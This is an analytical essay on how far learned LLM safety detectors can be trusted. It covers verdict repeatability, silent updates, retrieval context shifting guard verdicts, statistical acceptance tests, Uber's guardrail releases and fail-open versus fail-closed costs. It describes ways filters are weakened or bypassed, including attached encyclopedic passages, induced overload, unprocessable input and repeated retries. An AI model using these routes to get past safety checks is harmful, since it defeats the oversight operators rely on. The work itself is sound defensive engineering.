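Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often whole verdicts change between identical runs. They gave language models a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, and asked three times at temperature 0 whether the actions were safe or unsafe. Pairs of runs disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are too high to ignore, but they probably overstate the problem for a boundary filter, because the study deliberately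 included many borderline cases and a record of an agent's actions is harder to judge than one chat message. The models ran on the providers' own servers, so batching may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

### Silent updates

A provider can retrain a hosted detector, rewrite its rules or change a default setting without changing its name. Anthropic announced its retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier, but a customer who missed the announcement would have seen only a change in verdicts.

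In January 2026, an engineer at LG Electronics reported such a change in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum. Azure's filter had blocked two Korean prompts as highly violent, one asking for the latest IT news and the other for news about Yemen. It now rated both "low" and let them through, although the engineer's team had not changed its settings. A moderator closed the case with advice on filter settings but did not explain why the ratings had changed.

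Microsoft may have updated the classifier, or a different default configuration could explain the report. One complaint isn't enough to tell which. The new ratings were arguably better, since neither prompt is violent, but the engineer had no way to tell an improvement from a fault. Although the request specified a dated API version, that mainly fixes the format of requests and responses and doesn't necessarily fix the classifier.

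The surest way to prevent unannounced changes to a detector is to host it and keep a copy of its weights. A customer of a hosted detector can ask for a version that the provider promises not to change, and can also send it the same test messages every night. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, a test of 500 randomly chosen messages has a 99% chance of detecting at least one change. If the update changes only 0.1%, the chance falls to 39%. Messages that score near the threshold are the most sensitive test, because a small shift in the detector changes their verdicts first. They are especially useful with a service like Azure's, which returns severity levels instead of exact scores.

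### Harmless context

With the last cause, unlike the others, the detector's input does change, but only in ways that should not affect the verdict. Many applications look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The pharmacy might add a leaflet about ibuprofen. If its guard model reads the question and the leaflet together, it judges the leaflet as well as the question.

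*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding related passages changes a safety filter's verdicts. Three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models, all at temperature 0, judged 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets. Each model judged every question twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, from about 3% for the least affected model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by about seven percentage points.

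The researchers also tested the models as output filters on more than 54,000 responses. They added the passages to the question shown with each response but left the response itself unchanged. This changed 8.4% of verdicts. When She and colleagues checked 150 of these changes by hand, 64% were for the worse.

They did not report how often the verdicts would have changed with no passages added, so some of the changes may be the same variation that Weng and colleagues found between identical runs. That variation can't explain all of the changes, because identical runs should produce as many changes towards "safe" as towards "unsafe", and the passages pushed verdicts mainly towards "safe". An encyclopedic passage seems to make the surrounding text look more respectable. On 1,569 harmless questions, adding passages corrected more wrong blocks than it caused.

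The obvious remedies achieved little. A single passage caused most of the verdict changes, so attaching fewer documents would not help much. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes for most models, but for four of the five input filters a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer lowered the rate of changes by only 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on responses. The same setting caused detector errors in gpt-oss-20B, which ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

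The pharmacy could check the customer's question and the leaflet separately, but it would then miss harm that arises only from the combination. Judging text in context is one of the main reasons to use a learned detector. Engineers can still measure how often a harmless leaflet changes the verdict. If they attach five harmless leaflets in turn to each of 200 test messages, they get 1,000 comparisons. They don't have to label anything, because the verdict should stay the same each time.

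The wording of the policy can matter as much as the documents. Weng and colleagues rewrote their safety policy in ways that three human annotators agreed left its meaning intact, such as moving the exceptions to the top. They then subtracted the disagreement between identical runs:

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Additional changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
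| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the worst judges, but rewording had no statistically clear effect on it. Rewording changed the verdicts of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than chance did, so better models may reduce this problem. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number or notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. An operator whose detector reads a written policy should therefore treat every edit to that policy as a code change, even an edit that only corrects the layout.

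### Repeatable and correct

A learned detector with fixed weights, no sampling and batch-invariant arithmetic would count as deterministic under the definition given earlier. Engineers could rerun a disputed message through it and get the same answer, if they accept the extra computing time.

But a frozen classifier can be wrong in the same way every time. If Llama Guard 4 misses a harmful question when a leaflet is attached, batch-invariant arithmetic only ensures that it misses the question on every run. Suppose one detector makes the same 50 mistakes each time it judges the same 1,000 messages, while another makes about 20 that vary a little between runs. The pharmacy's customers are better off with the second detector, even though the first is easier to debug.

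Rules can be consistently wrong too, like the card finder that mistakes certain order numbers for card numbers. But an engineer can correct the card rule and work out from the code which other inputs the correction affects, whereas retraining a classifier can change its verdicts on any input. Chen found, for example, that training a detector on legal questions made it worse at general safety questions.

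Formal verification might narrow this gap by proving how a detector behaves across a whole region of inputs instead of testing them one at a time. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts this for guard classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Its method marks out regions of a model's internal representations that correspond to harmful content, then checks mathematically whether the classifier flags everything inside them. Every classifier it examined left some points unflagged. The proofs are exact, but they apply to regions the researchers defined, and a point inside such a region may not correspond to a sentence anyone would write. For now, the method is better at showing that a detector has gaps than at certifying one for use.

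### Pinned versions and golden sets

Engineers cannot determine a learned detector's behaviour by reading its weights, so they have to use controlled comparisons, which need a fixed starting point. The pharmacy should record, or "pin", the exact weights, prompt template, policy text, threshold, serving software and type of chip. The software and chip matter because Thinking Machines Lab warns that changing either can produce slightly different numbers. If the pharmacy logs this version record with every verdict, an engineer can reconstruct the detector that made it.

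Each new version then has to pass a golden set, a fixed collection of examples with labels that nobody seriously disputes. An exact test would compare the new scores with the old ones digit by digit and fail on harmless rounding. A better test asks for the right verdict with some room to spare. With a threshold of 0.5, it might look like this:

```
for each example in golden_set:
    s = detector.score(example.text)
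    if example is harmful:   require s >= 0.60
    if example is harmless:  require s <= 0.40
```

A harmful example that scores 0.52 is on the right side of the threshold but fails this test. That failure is useful because the next small change could push the score below 0.5. Engineers should choose the margin before they see a new version's results. They could run the set 100 times on a busy server, measure how far the scores drift, and set a margin several times as wide. Thinking Machines Lab criticises loosening a test's tolerance because the test has failed. That is tempting here, since a wider allowance for drift can hide almost any failure.

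Testing against the golden set can catch new mistakes on familiar cases, but it can't show how often the detector will be wrong on live traffic, because the set's makers chose examples that were clear.

### Statistical acceptance

To estimate an error rate, the pharmacy needs a random sample of the traffic the detector will face. Suppose the detector judges $n$ independent legitimate messages and blocks none of them. If its true false-block rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

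$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 6,000 messages this gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/6000} \approx 0.0005,$$

or 0.05%. The test cannot show that the detector never blocks a legitimate message. It supports the more modest claim that the detector wrongly blocks at most about one in 2,000, which for the pharmacy's 100,000 messages a day would still allow 50 wrong blocks. Smaller samples support much weaker claims:

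| Legitimate messages tested, none blocked | 95% upper bound on the false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 238 | 1.3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |

(The figure of 2.9% given earlier for 125 prompts comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) In Chen's tests, one detector blocked none of 238 harmless questions and another blocked one. The upper bounds on their rates of blocking harmless questions are 1.3% and 2.0%, so 238 questions are far too few to support a claim of 0.05%.

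A test that allows no false blocks can also reject good detectors. A detector with a true false-block rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the allowed maximum, would still block at least one of 6,000 legitimate messages 45% of the time. If the pharmacy tested 21,100 messages instead, it could allow up to five false blocks and still claim a rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. The same detector would pass this test about 98% of the time.

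The calculation assumes that the messages are independent. If the 6,000 messages are 600 messages with ten slight variations each, the bound may be closer to 0.5%. The sample must also resemble the detector's real work, since a clean result on questions about deliveries would be weak evidence of how it handles questions about medicines. Finally, the sample must be fresh. If a team tests 20 versions that each have a true rate of exactly 0.05%, the chance that at least one passes the zero-failure test is 64%. Engineers who correct a detector's mistakes on a sample and then test it on the same sample learn very little. Chen avoided a related mistake by choosing the threshold on one set of data and reporting results on another.

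Miss rates are much harder to bound, because people have to search the messages the detector allowed as well as those it blocked. If one message in a thousand is harmful, they would have to read about 60,000 to find 60 harmful ones, and even if the detector had caught all 60, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* reports that one classifier caught 76% of harmful content, with a 95% interval from 73% to 80%, and passed the acceptance standard. Another caught 72%, but its interval was much wider, from 58% to 83%, and it failed. Attackers also change their methods once a filter is in place, so a sample of past attacks is not a random sample of future ones.

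### How Uber releases a new policy

Uber's Persona Guardrail puts most of these ideas together. Pal and colleagues treat each change to an agent's allowlist or blocklist as a new release, even though the language model stays the same. A release goes through these steps:

1. Developers copy the current lists and edit the copy. The system then saves the edited lists as a frozen snapshot, which later edits cannot alter. Every subsequent step uses this snapshot.
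2. The team tests the snapshot on a golden pool of clear cases, an adversarial pool of attacks and difficult boundary cases, and a production pool drawn from live traffic. It must meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, fixed in advance, on all of them.
3. A person who did not make the change reviews it. No policy becomes active without this approval.
4. The snapshot runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team looks into cases where its verdicts differ from the active policy's.
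5. The new policy starts to block messages in a limited rollout, then takes over fully if nothing goes wrong. If it performs worse, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

The team keeps the examples that prompted a change apart from those that test it. Near-duplicates, messages from related conversations and variants of the same attack go into the same group, so the guardrail can't pass by handling a lightly edited copy of an example its developers have studied. Grouping them also helps with the independence that the statistical bound requires.

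Shadow mode doesn't directly give an error rate, because the old policy may be the one that is wrong. Suppose the two policies disagree on 40 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers find the new one right on 25 and the old one on 15. The new policy then makes ten fewer mistakes, but the comparison doesn't count messages that both policies get wrong. To address this, Uber has a stronger language model judge unlabelled messages without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

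This process is sensible, and most of it would benefit rules in code too. But Pal and colleagues don't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is. Their reported false-block rate of under 1% could come from a test of 299 harmless messages with none blocked, or from a test of millions. The snapshot freezes the lists but not the shared classifier, so Uber would need to repeat the tests for every agent if it replaced that model.

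### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about repeatability, and an experiment could resolve that part fairly cheaply. Researchers would run the same 10,000 ordinary messages 100 times through each of several pinned guard models, on servers with varying load, with and without batch-invariant arithmetic. They would report how many verdicts changed and how close those messages' scores were to the threshold. Thinking Machines Lab tested long answers and Weng and colleagues tested judges of agents, so neither measured this for a boundary filter. If fewer than one verdict in 10,000 changed, lack of repeatability would no longer be a serious objection. Adding harmless documents to the messages would also supply the baseline missing from She and colleagues' study.

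The harder disagreement is over whether tests on a sample predict what happens after release. Operators could publish an upper bound on the false-block rate before each release, then have independent reviewers check a random sample of the blocked messages over the following months. If bounds at 95% confidence held in about 19 out of 20 releases, operators could rely on this form of testing for learned detectors, even though it differs from a unit test. If the false-block rate in live traffic regularly exceeded the bounds, supporters of rules would be right that passing a test means much less for a classifier than for code. For miss rates, the comparison would have to include attackers who know the filter exists, and its result would hold only until they found a new method.

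## What detector failures cost and who can cause them

People who favour failing open mostly have accidental detector failures in mind, while those who favour failing closed are mostly thinking of detectors that someone breaks on purpose. Both can be right about their own case, because the better choice can change from open to closed when the errors are deliberate, even if the traffic and the consequences of each error stay the same.

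### Adding up the downtime

A service that fails closed works only while the model and every detector work. Suppose the model and two detectors are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently of each other. The service is then available for

$$0.999^3 \approx 0.997,$$

or 99.7% of the time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service is down for about 130 of them, compared with 43 for the model alone. If both detectors fail open, the downtime stays at 43 minutes, but for about 86 minutes at least one check is missing.

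Failing closed adds between 0 and 87 minutes of downtime a month, depending on how much the failures of the three parts overlap. It adds none if the parts always fail at the same time. Assuming independent failures gives close to the worst case, because total downtime would still be 130 minutes, to the nearest minute, if the parts never failed together.

In practice, detectors and models often fail together. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI had about half an hour of errors because an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued jobs at once, which reduced the capacity available to its models (OpenAI, 2026). Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026), a copy of the status notices, lists OpenAI's moderation service as degraded along with the services that generate answers. A pharmacy that used OpenAI for both its model and its detector would have lost little by failing closed, since the model was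 already unreliable. Similarly, IsDown's *Workers AI* (2026) reports an hour-long fault at Cloudflare in February that affected both Workers AI, which runs models, and the company's filter, Firewall for AI.

Buying the model and the detector from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail separately. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes how all three companies had trouble within 90 minutes of each other on the morning of 3 September 2026. SpaceX reported an outage at its Memphis data centre, where it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. OpenAI blamed a routing error, though some people suspected that users of the other two services had switched to OpenAI and overloaded it.

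If a service had its model at Anthropic and its detector at OpenAI, and the elevated errors were complete outages, failing closed would have added no downtime that morning, because OpenAI's 92-minute outage fell entirely within Anthropic's 173-minute one. Had the same two outages happened on different days, a service that fails closed would have stopped for 265 minutes in total. Overlapping outages therefore reduce the downtime added by failing closed, but they also make another company's detector less useful as a backup.

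The 99.9% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, which would mean about four minutes of downtime in 30 days. But the 99.99% covers twelve components, presumably including moderation, and combines all customer tiers, models and types of error. If it is a plain average, one component could have been down for 52 minutes a month while the other eleven had no downtime.

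Single incidents can last much longer than such averages suggest. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) reports an hour and a half of trouble with its moderation model that June. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of more than 36 hours in November. OpenAI did not publish the share of calls that failed. A detector with 99.9% availability may be down for 8.8 hours a year, so if every call had failed, the outage would have used up four years of that allowance. If only a tenth failed, it was equivalent to 3.6 hours of complete failure.

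Broader counts of outages are even harder to apply to filters. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed 3.72 million problem reports from US users of its Downdetector site. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The total number of such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

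Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. It had almost no reports in early 2025 and many more users a year later, so part of the increase probably reflects its growth. The other three services together had 12 such days, up from at most 6 a year earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) adds that the cause of an outage could lie in the application, the cloud, the login service or several other layers. Ookla did not separate safety filters from these other causes, so its data supports the claim that AI services break often enough to plan for, but it can't be used to estimate how often detectors fail.

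### When to block after an error

Downtime is only one side of the comparison. Let $q$ be the chance that a request is harmful, given that the detector had an error on it. Let $H$ be the expected cost of serving a harmful request and $B$ the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Letting the request through costs $qH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-q)B$. The operator should therefore block when

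$$qH > (1-q)B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The earlier comparisons, in which a harmful answer had to be 999 times as bad as a refusal, are special cases of this rule.

$H$ is an average over all the possible outcomes after the request gets through, so it can be far smaller than the damage in the worst case. Suppose the model itself refuses 90% of harmful requests, one answer in 1,000 leads to real damage, and that damage averages $10 million. Then $H$ is $0.1 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000$, or $1,000. If a wrongful refusal wastes ten cents' worth of somebody's time, $B$ is $0.10 and $H/B$ is 10,000.

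$B$ also varies, from small for a question about a parcel to large for the question about a blood thinner at night. A clear message lowers $B$, because a user who sees a request to shorten her question loses less than one who sees an unexplained error.

The hardest quantity to estimate is $q$. It equals the harmful share of all traffic only if harmful and legitimate requests are equally likely to cause an error.

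### A day with 10 million requests

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful requests when it works, and 0.1% of checks end in a random error. $H/B$ is 10,000, as in the example above.

On such a day about 10,000 legitimate requests run into an error, and failing closed refuses them all. Only 0.1 harmful requests do, or one every ten days. Here is the comparison, with costs in units of $B$, first for random errors and then for two cases in which attackers can cause errors as well:

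| Who causes errors | Legitimate requests with an error | Harmful requests with an error | Cost of failing closed | Cost of failing open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random errors only) | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The sender of one harmful request a day | 10,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| The senders of all 100 harmful requests | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

When errors are random, failing open causes a tenth as much loss as failing closed. If every attacker can cause an error, failing open causes a hundred times as much loss as failing closed, even though the traffic and the loss from each kind of mistake are unchanged. In the rule, $q$ has risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which lowers the break-even value of $H/B$ from 99,999 to 100.

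The detector's 95% catch rate hardly affects this. It would have missed five of the 100 harmful requests anyway, so compared with a filter that never has errors, failing open lets through 95 more in the last row and about 0.1 more in the first. Uber tested its guardrail against language models acting as attackers, and Pal and colleagues report that it still blocked over 85% of attacks when the strongest attacker had the full allowlist. At 85%, failing open would let through 85 more harmful requests in the last row, and failing closed would be just as clearly better.

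The middle row matters most for a real decision. One harmful request is as bad as 10,000 refusals here, so a single deliberate error a day is enough to make failing closed the better choice. An operator who wants to fail open would have to be confident that fewer than about 1 in 110 attackers can cause an error.

People can have the same effect without any skill by repeating their requests. The table counts each harmful request once, as if people gave up after a refusal. If each of the 100 were repeated ten times, random errors alone would affect one harmful request a day, and the two policies would do almost exactly the same amount of damage. Operators who fail open therefore need to limit repeated attempts from the same account.

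Making the detector more reliable affects the choice between failing open and failing closed only when attackers can cause errors. If all errors are random, halving them halves the harm from both policies. If attackers also cause errors, reducing the accidental ones means that failing closed refuses fewer innocent users. If random errors fell to 0.01%, failing closed would refuse 1,000 legitimate requests a day, and about one deliberate error every ten days would be enough to justify it. Supporters of failing closed therefore have a good reason to spend money on reliability, beyond keeping customers happy.

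For the most severe harms, blocking is better even when every error is random and nobody triggers one deliberately. If serving a request for help with a chemical weapon is on average a million times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, for example, $H/B$ exceeds 99,999.

### Errors that users can cause

Some detector errors have nothing to do with users. The 2025 outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare started with faulty data that the companies had distributed themselves. Users can also cause errors, either by sending more traffic than a detector can handle or by sending input that it can't process. These two causes have different consequences if the filter fails closed.

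Refusing input that the detector can't process mostly affects the person who sent it. An attacker gains nothing, and legitimate users are affected only when they send such input by accident. How often they do depends on the limits the operator sets.

Uber's length limit gives a rare measurement of this. In production, its guardrail rejected 2.1% of 23,738 inputs for being too long. At the same rate, the service in the example would reject 210,000 requests a day, 21 times as many as it loses to random errors. If nearly all of them were legitimate, and all 100 attackers exploited the gap, letting over-long requests through unchecked would still do less harm overall unless $H/B$ exceeded about 2,100.

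With $H/B$ at 10,000, Uber's policy is therefore defensible, but it rejects a significant number of legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues' production false-block rate of under 1% can hardly include these rejections unless more than half of the long inputs deserved blocking, and they don't report how many did. Checking long input in overlapping pieces, or sending it to a slower detector with a higher length limit, would probably save more legitimate requests than any improvement in the server's uptime.

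Overload is harder to handle, because failing closed then refuses everyone. Suppose an attacker overloads the detector in the example for ten minutes, during which about 69,400 legitimate requests arrive. If all 100 harmful requests arrive in the same ten minutes, failing open does as much harm as 1,000,000 wrongful refusals, while failing closed causes about 69,400, so the service should still fail closed. But this lets an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service cause as many refusals in ten minutes as random errors cause in a week. Failing open would prevent that disruption, so the right policy depends partly on whether the operator's likely attackers want dangerous answers or want to stop the service.

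Limiting how much of the detector's capacity one account can use helps under both policies, as does keeping spare capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI's moderation service was slow and returned errors for 73 minutes, based on the times in Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), and OpenAI relieved the problem by adding capacity. OpenAI gave no cause and there is no sign of an attack, but if adding capacity lowers the error rate, heavy traffic could plausibly raise it.

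Uber's figures are also evidence against assuming a fixed error rate of 0.1%, as the example does. At 30 requests per second, the 100 ms deadline considered earlier would have turned about 1% of checks into errors, even though the accelerator chip was less than 65% busy. An operator can lower the error rate by allowing more time, so it is partly a choice.

Bad input can also have the same effect as overload. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in which one bad input could hold up every other request in the process for two minutes. If that gateway had failed closed, it would have refused many people's requests because of a single message.

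Pandey and Singh's claim that controls are most likely to fail while a model provider is in trouble also affects estimates of the harm from detector errors. If the errors cluster in those periods, some do no harm, because the model couldn't have answered anyway. In the counter bug described earlier, however, the gateway kept refusing requests after the provider had recovered, until someone reset the count by hand, so the harm continued after the outage. The catalogue draws on one gateway's bug reports and the researchers' own tests, so it can't show which effect is more common. Pandey and Singh also work for Metriqual, which gives them a commercial interest in gateway reliability.

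An operator can sometimes tell from the pattern of errors which case applies. If one message fails on two separate copies of the detector while the messages around it pass, the message is probably the cause. Blocking it affects one person, and $q$ is much higher than usual. If everything fails at once, an error gives no information about any one message, and $q$ is close to the harmful share of traffic at that moment. In the worked example, this would favour blocking messages that fail in isolation and letting messages through in a general outage, as long as harmful requests did not surge during it. A short grace period followed by blocking is roughly the opposite policy, and it suits operators who worry more about outages with no clear end.

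### Failures without an error

These sums count only failures that produce an error. Pandey and Singh distinguish "loud" failures, which set off ordinary alarms, from "silent" ones, in which requests appear to succeed. In one of their prototypes, conversations kept their context almost perfectly when five ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once, because the gateway sent the backup model fragments of other people's conversations. Every request returned a success code. A filter placed before that step would have approved one conversation while the model answered another, and no setting for detector errors would have applied.

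Pandey and Singh expect silent failures to be under-reported, because engineers file bugs about what they see in their monitoring. Public incident lists probably have the same bias and overstate the share of filter failures that block traffic, since users notice those.

In the clearest recent case of a failing AI safety detector, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) announced "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" on 27 October 2026. This detector looks for subjects such as violent crime and hate speech in prompts and, according to Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*, sets a field to "true" if it finds one. If a customer's rule blocks a prompt only when the field is "true", a detector that returns nothing lets the prompt through, even if the customer would have preferred to block prompts when the detector fails. In its first two notices, Cloudflare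 did not say what share of prompts was affected or what happened to them.

According to IsDown's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026), Cloudflare's gateway did not correctly scan certain prompts for data loss (private information leaving a company) during an incident in May. The wording suggests that the gateway let those prompts through. IsDown gives the duration as 22 minutes in one place and 6 in another. Even 6 minutes would be enough for a busy service to send out many card numbers.

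Some detector faults last much longer. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes a fault that began before 1 April and affected some customers of its bot detection. Cloudflare switched off the affected detections while it worked on them, and began gradually turning them back on on 18 May, at least 47 days after the fault started. By comparison, a detector that is down 0.1% of the time is down for 68 minutes in 47 days. A partial fault in an AI safety classifier could go unnoticed in the same way as the Cloudflare fault, although bot detection is a different task.

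A fault can also produce false refusals that look like verdicts. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an 85-minute incident on 29 July 2026. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an API reply that uses "Invalid prompt" for a prompt flagged under the usage policy. If the July errors were of this kind, the service was wrongly reporting violations, and an operator who had set everything to fail open would still have been blocked. OpenAI gave no cause, so this is a guess.

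### Figures that operators do not publish

The disagreement persists partly because the numbers it depends on are private. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that companies can't judge how likely a failure is to recur when several providers fail together without a clear common cause. For filters, even the basic counts are missing:

| Unpublished figure | What it would settle |
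|---|---|
| Detector errors per million requests, by cause and separate from violations | How many legitimate requests failing closed would refuse |
| Share of detector downtime that coincides with model downtime | Whether two detectors add nearly nothing or 87 minutes a month |
| What happened to requests during each incident | How often filters fail open in practice, including by accident |
| Share of refused users who try again and succeed | Much of $B$ |
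| Share of requests with errors that were harmful | $q$ |

Some operators must already have part of this information. Uber's monitoring covers availability, response times and rejections for length, but Pal and colleagues publish only the last two. They also warn that the share of traffic a filter blocks is not an error rate, so a company that published only its block counts would not answer any of these questions.

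The last row would be the most useful and is fairly easy to measure. If a service fails open and scans the unchecked messages later, people can review the ones the scan flags. With $H/B$ at 10,000, blocking becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 1 in 10,000. By the statistical rule used earlier for false blocks, finding no harmful requests among 30,000 independent errors would show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below that level, not counting harmful requests the scan misses. The service in the example would collect that many errors in three days.

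The value of $q$ depends on the policy. Attackers have no reason to cause errors in a service that fails closed, so an operator might measure a low $q$ there, switch to failing open and then see it rise. Even a service that already fails open could have a low $q$ only because attackers haven't noticed that it does.

Operators could get a more durable answer by paying testers to cause detector errors, much as Anthropic paid people to look for misses in its classifiers. They would then compare the error rate on the testers' requests with the ordinary rate. In the worked example, failing open would still have the lower expected loss if skilled testers caused errors on fewer than 1 in 110 requests. If they caused errors on 1 in 10, the expected loss from failing closed would be about a tenth of that from failing open. Testing can't be used to estimate $H$, though, and no operator has enough past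 cases to estimate it for a request that might contribute to a mass killing.
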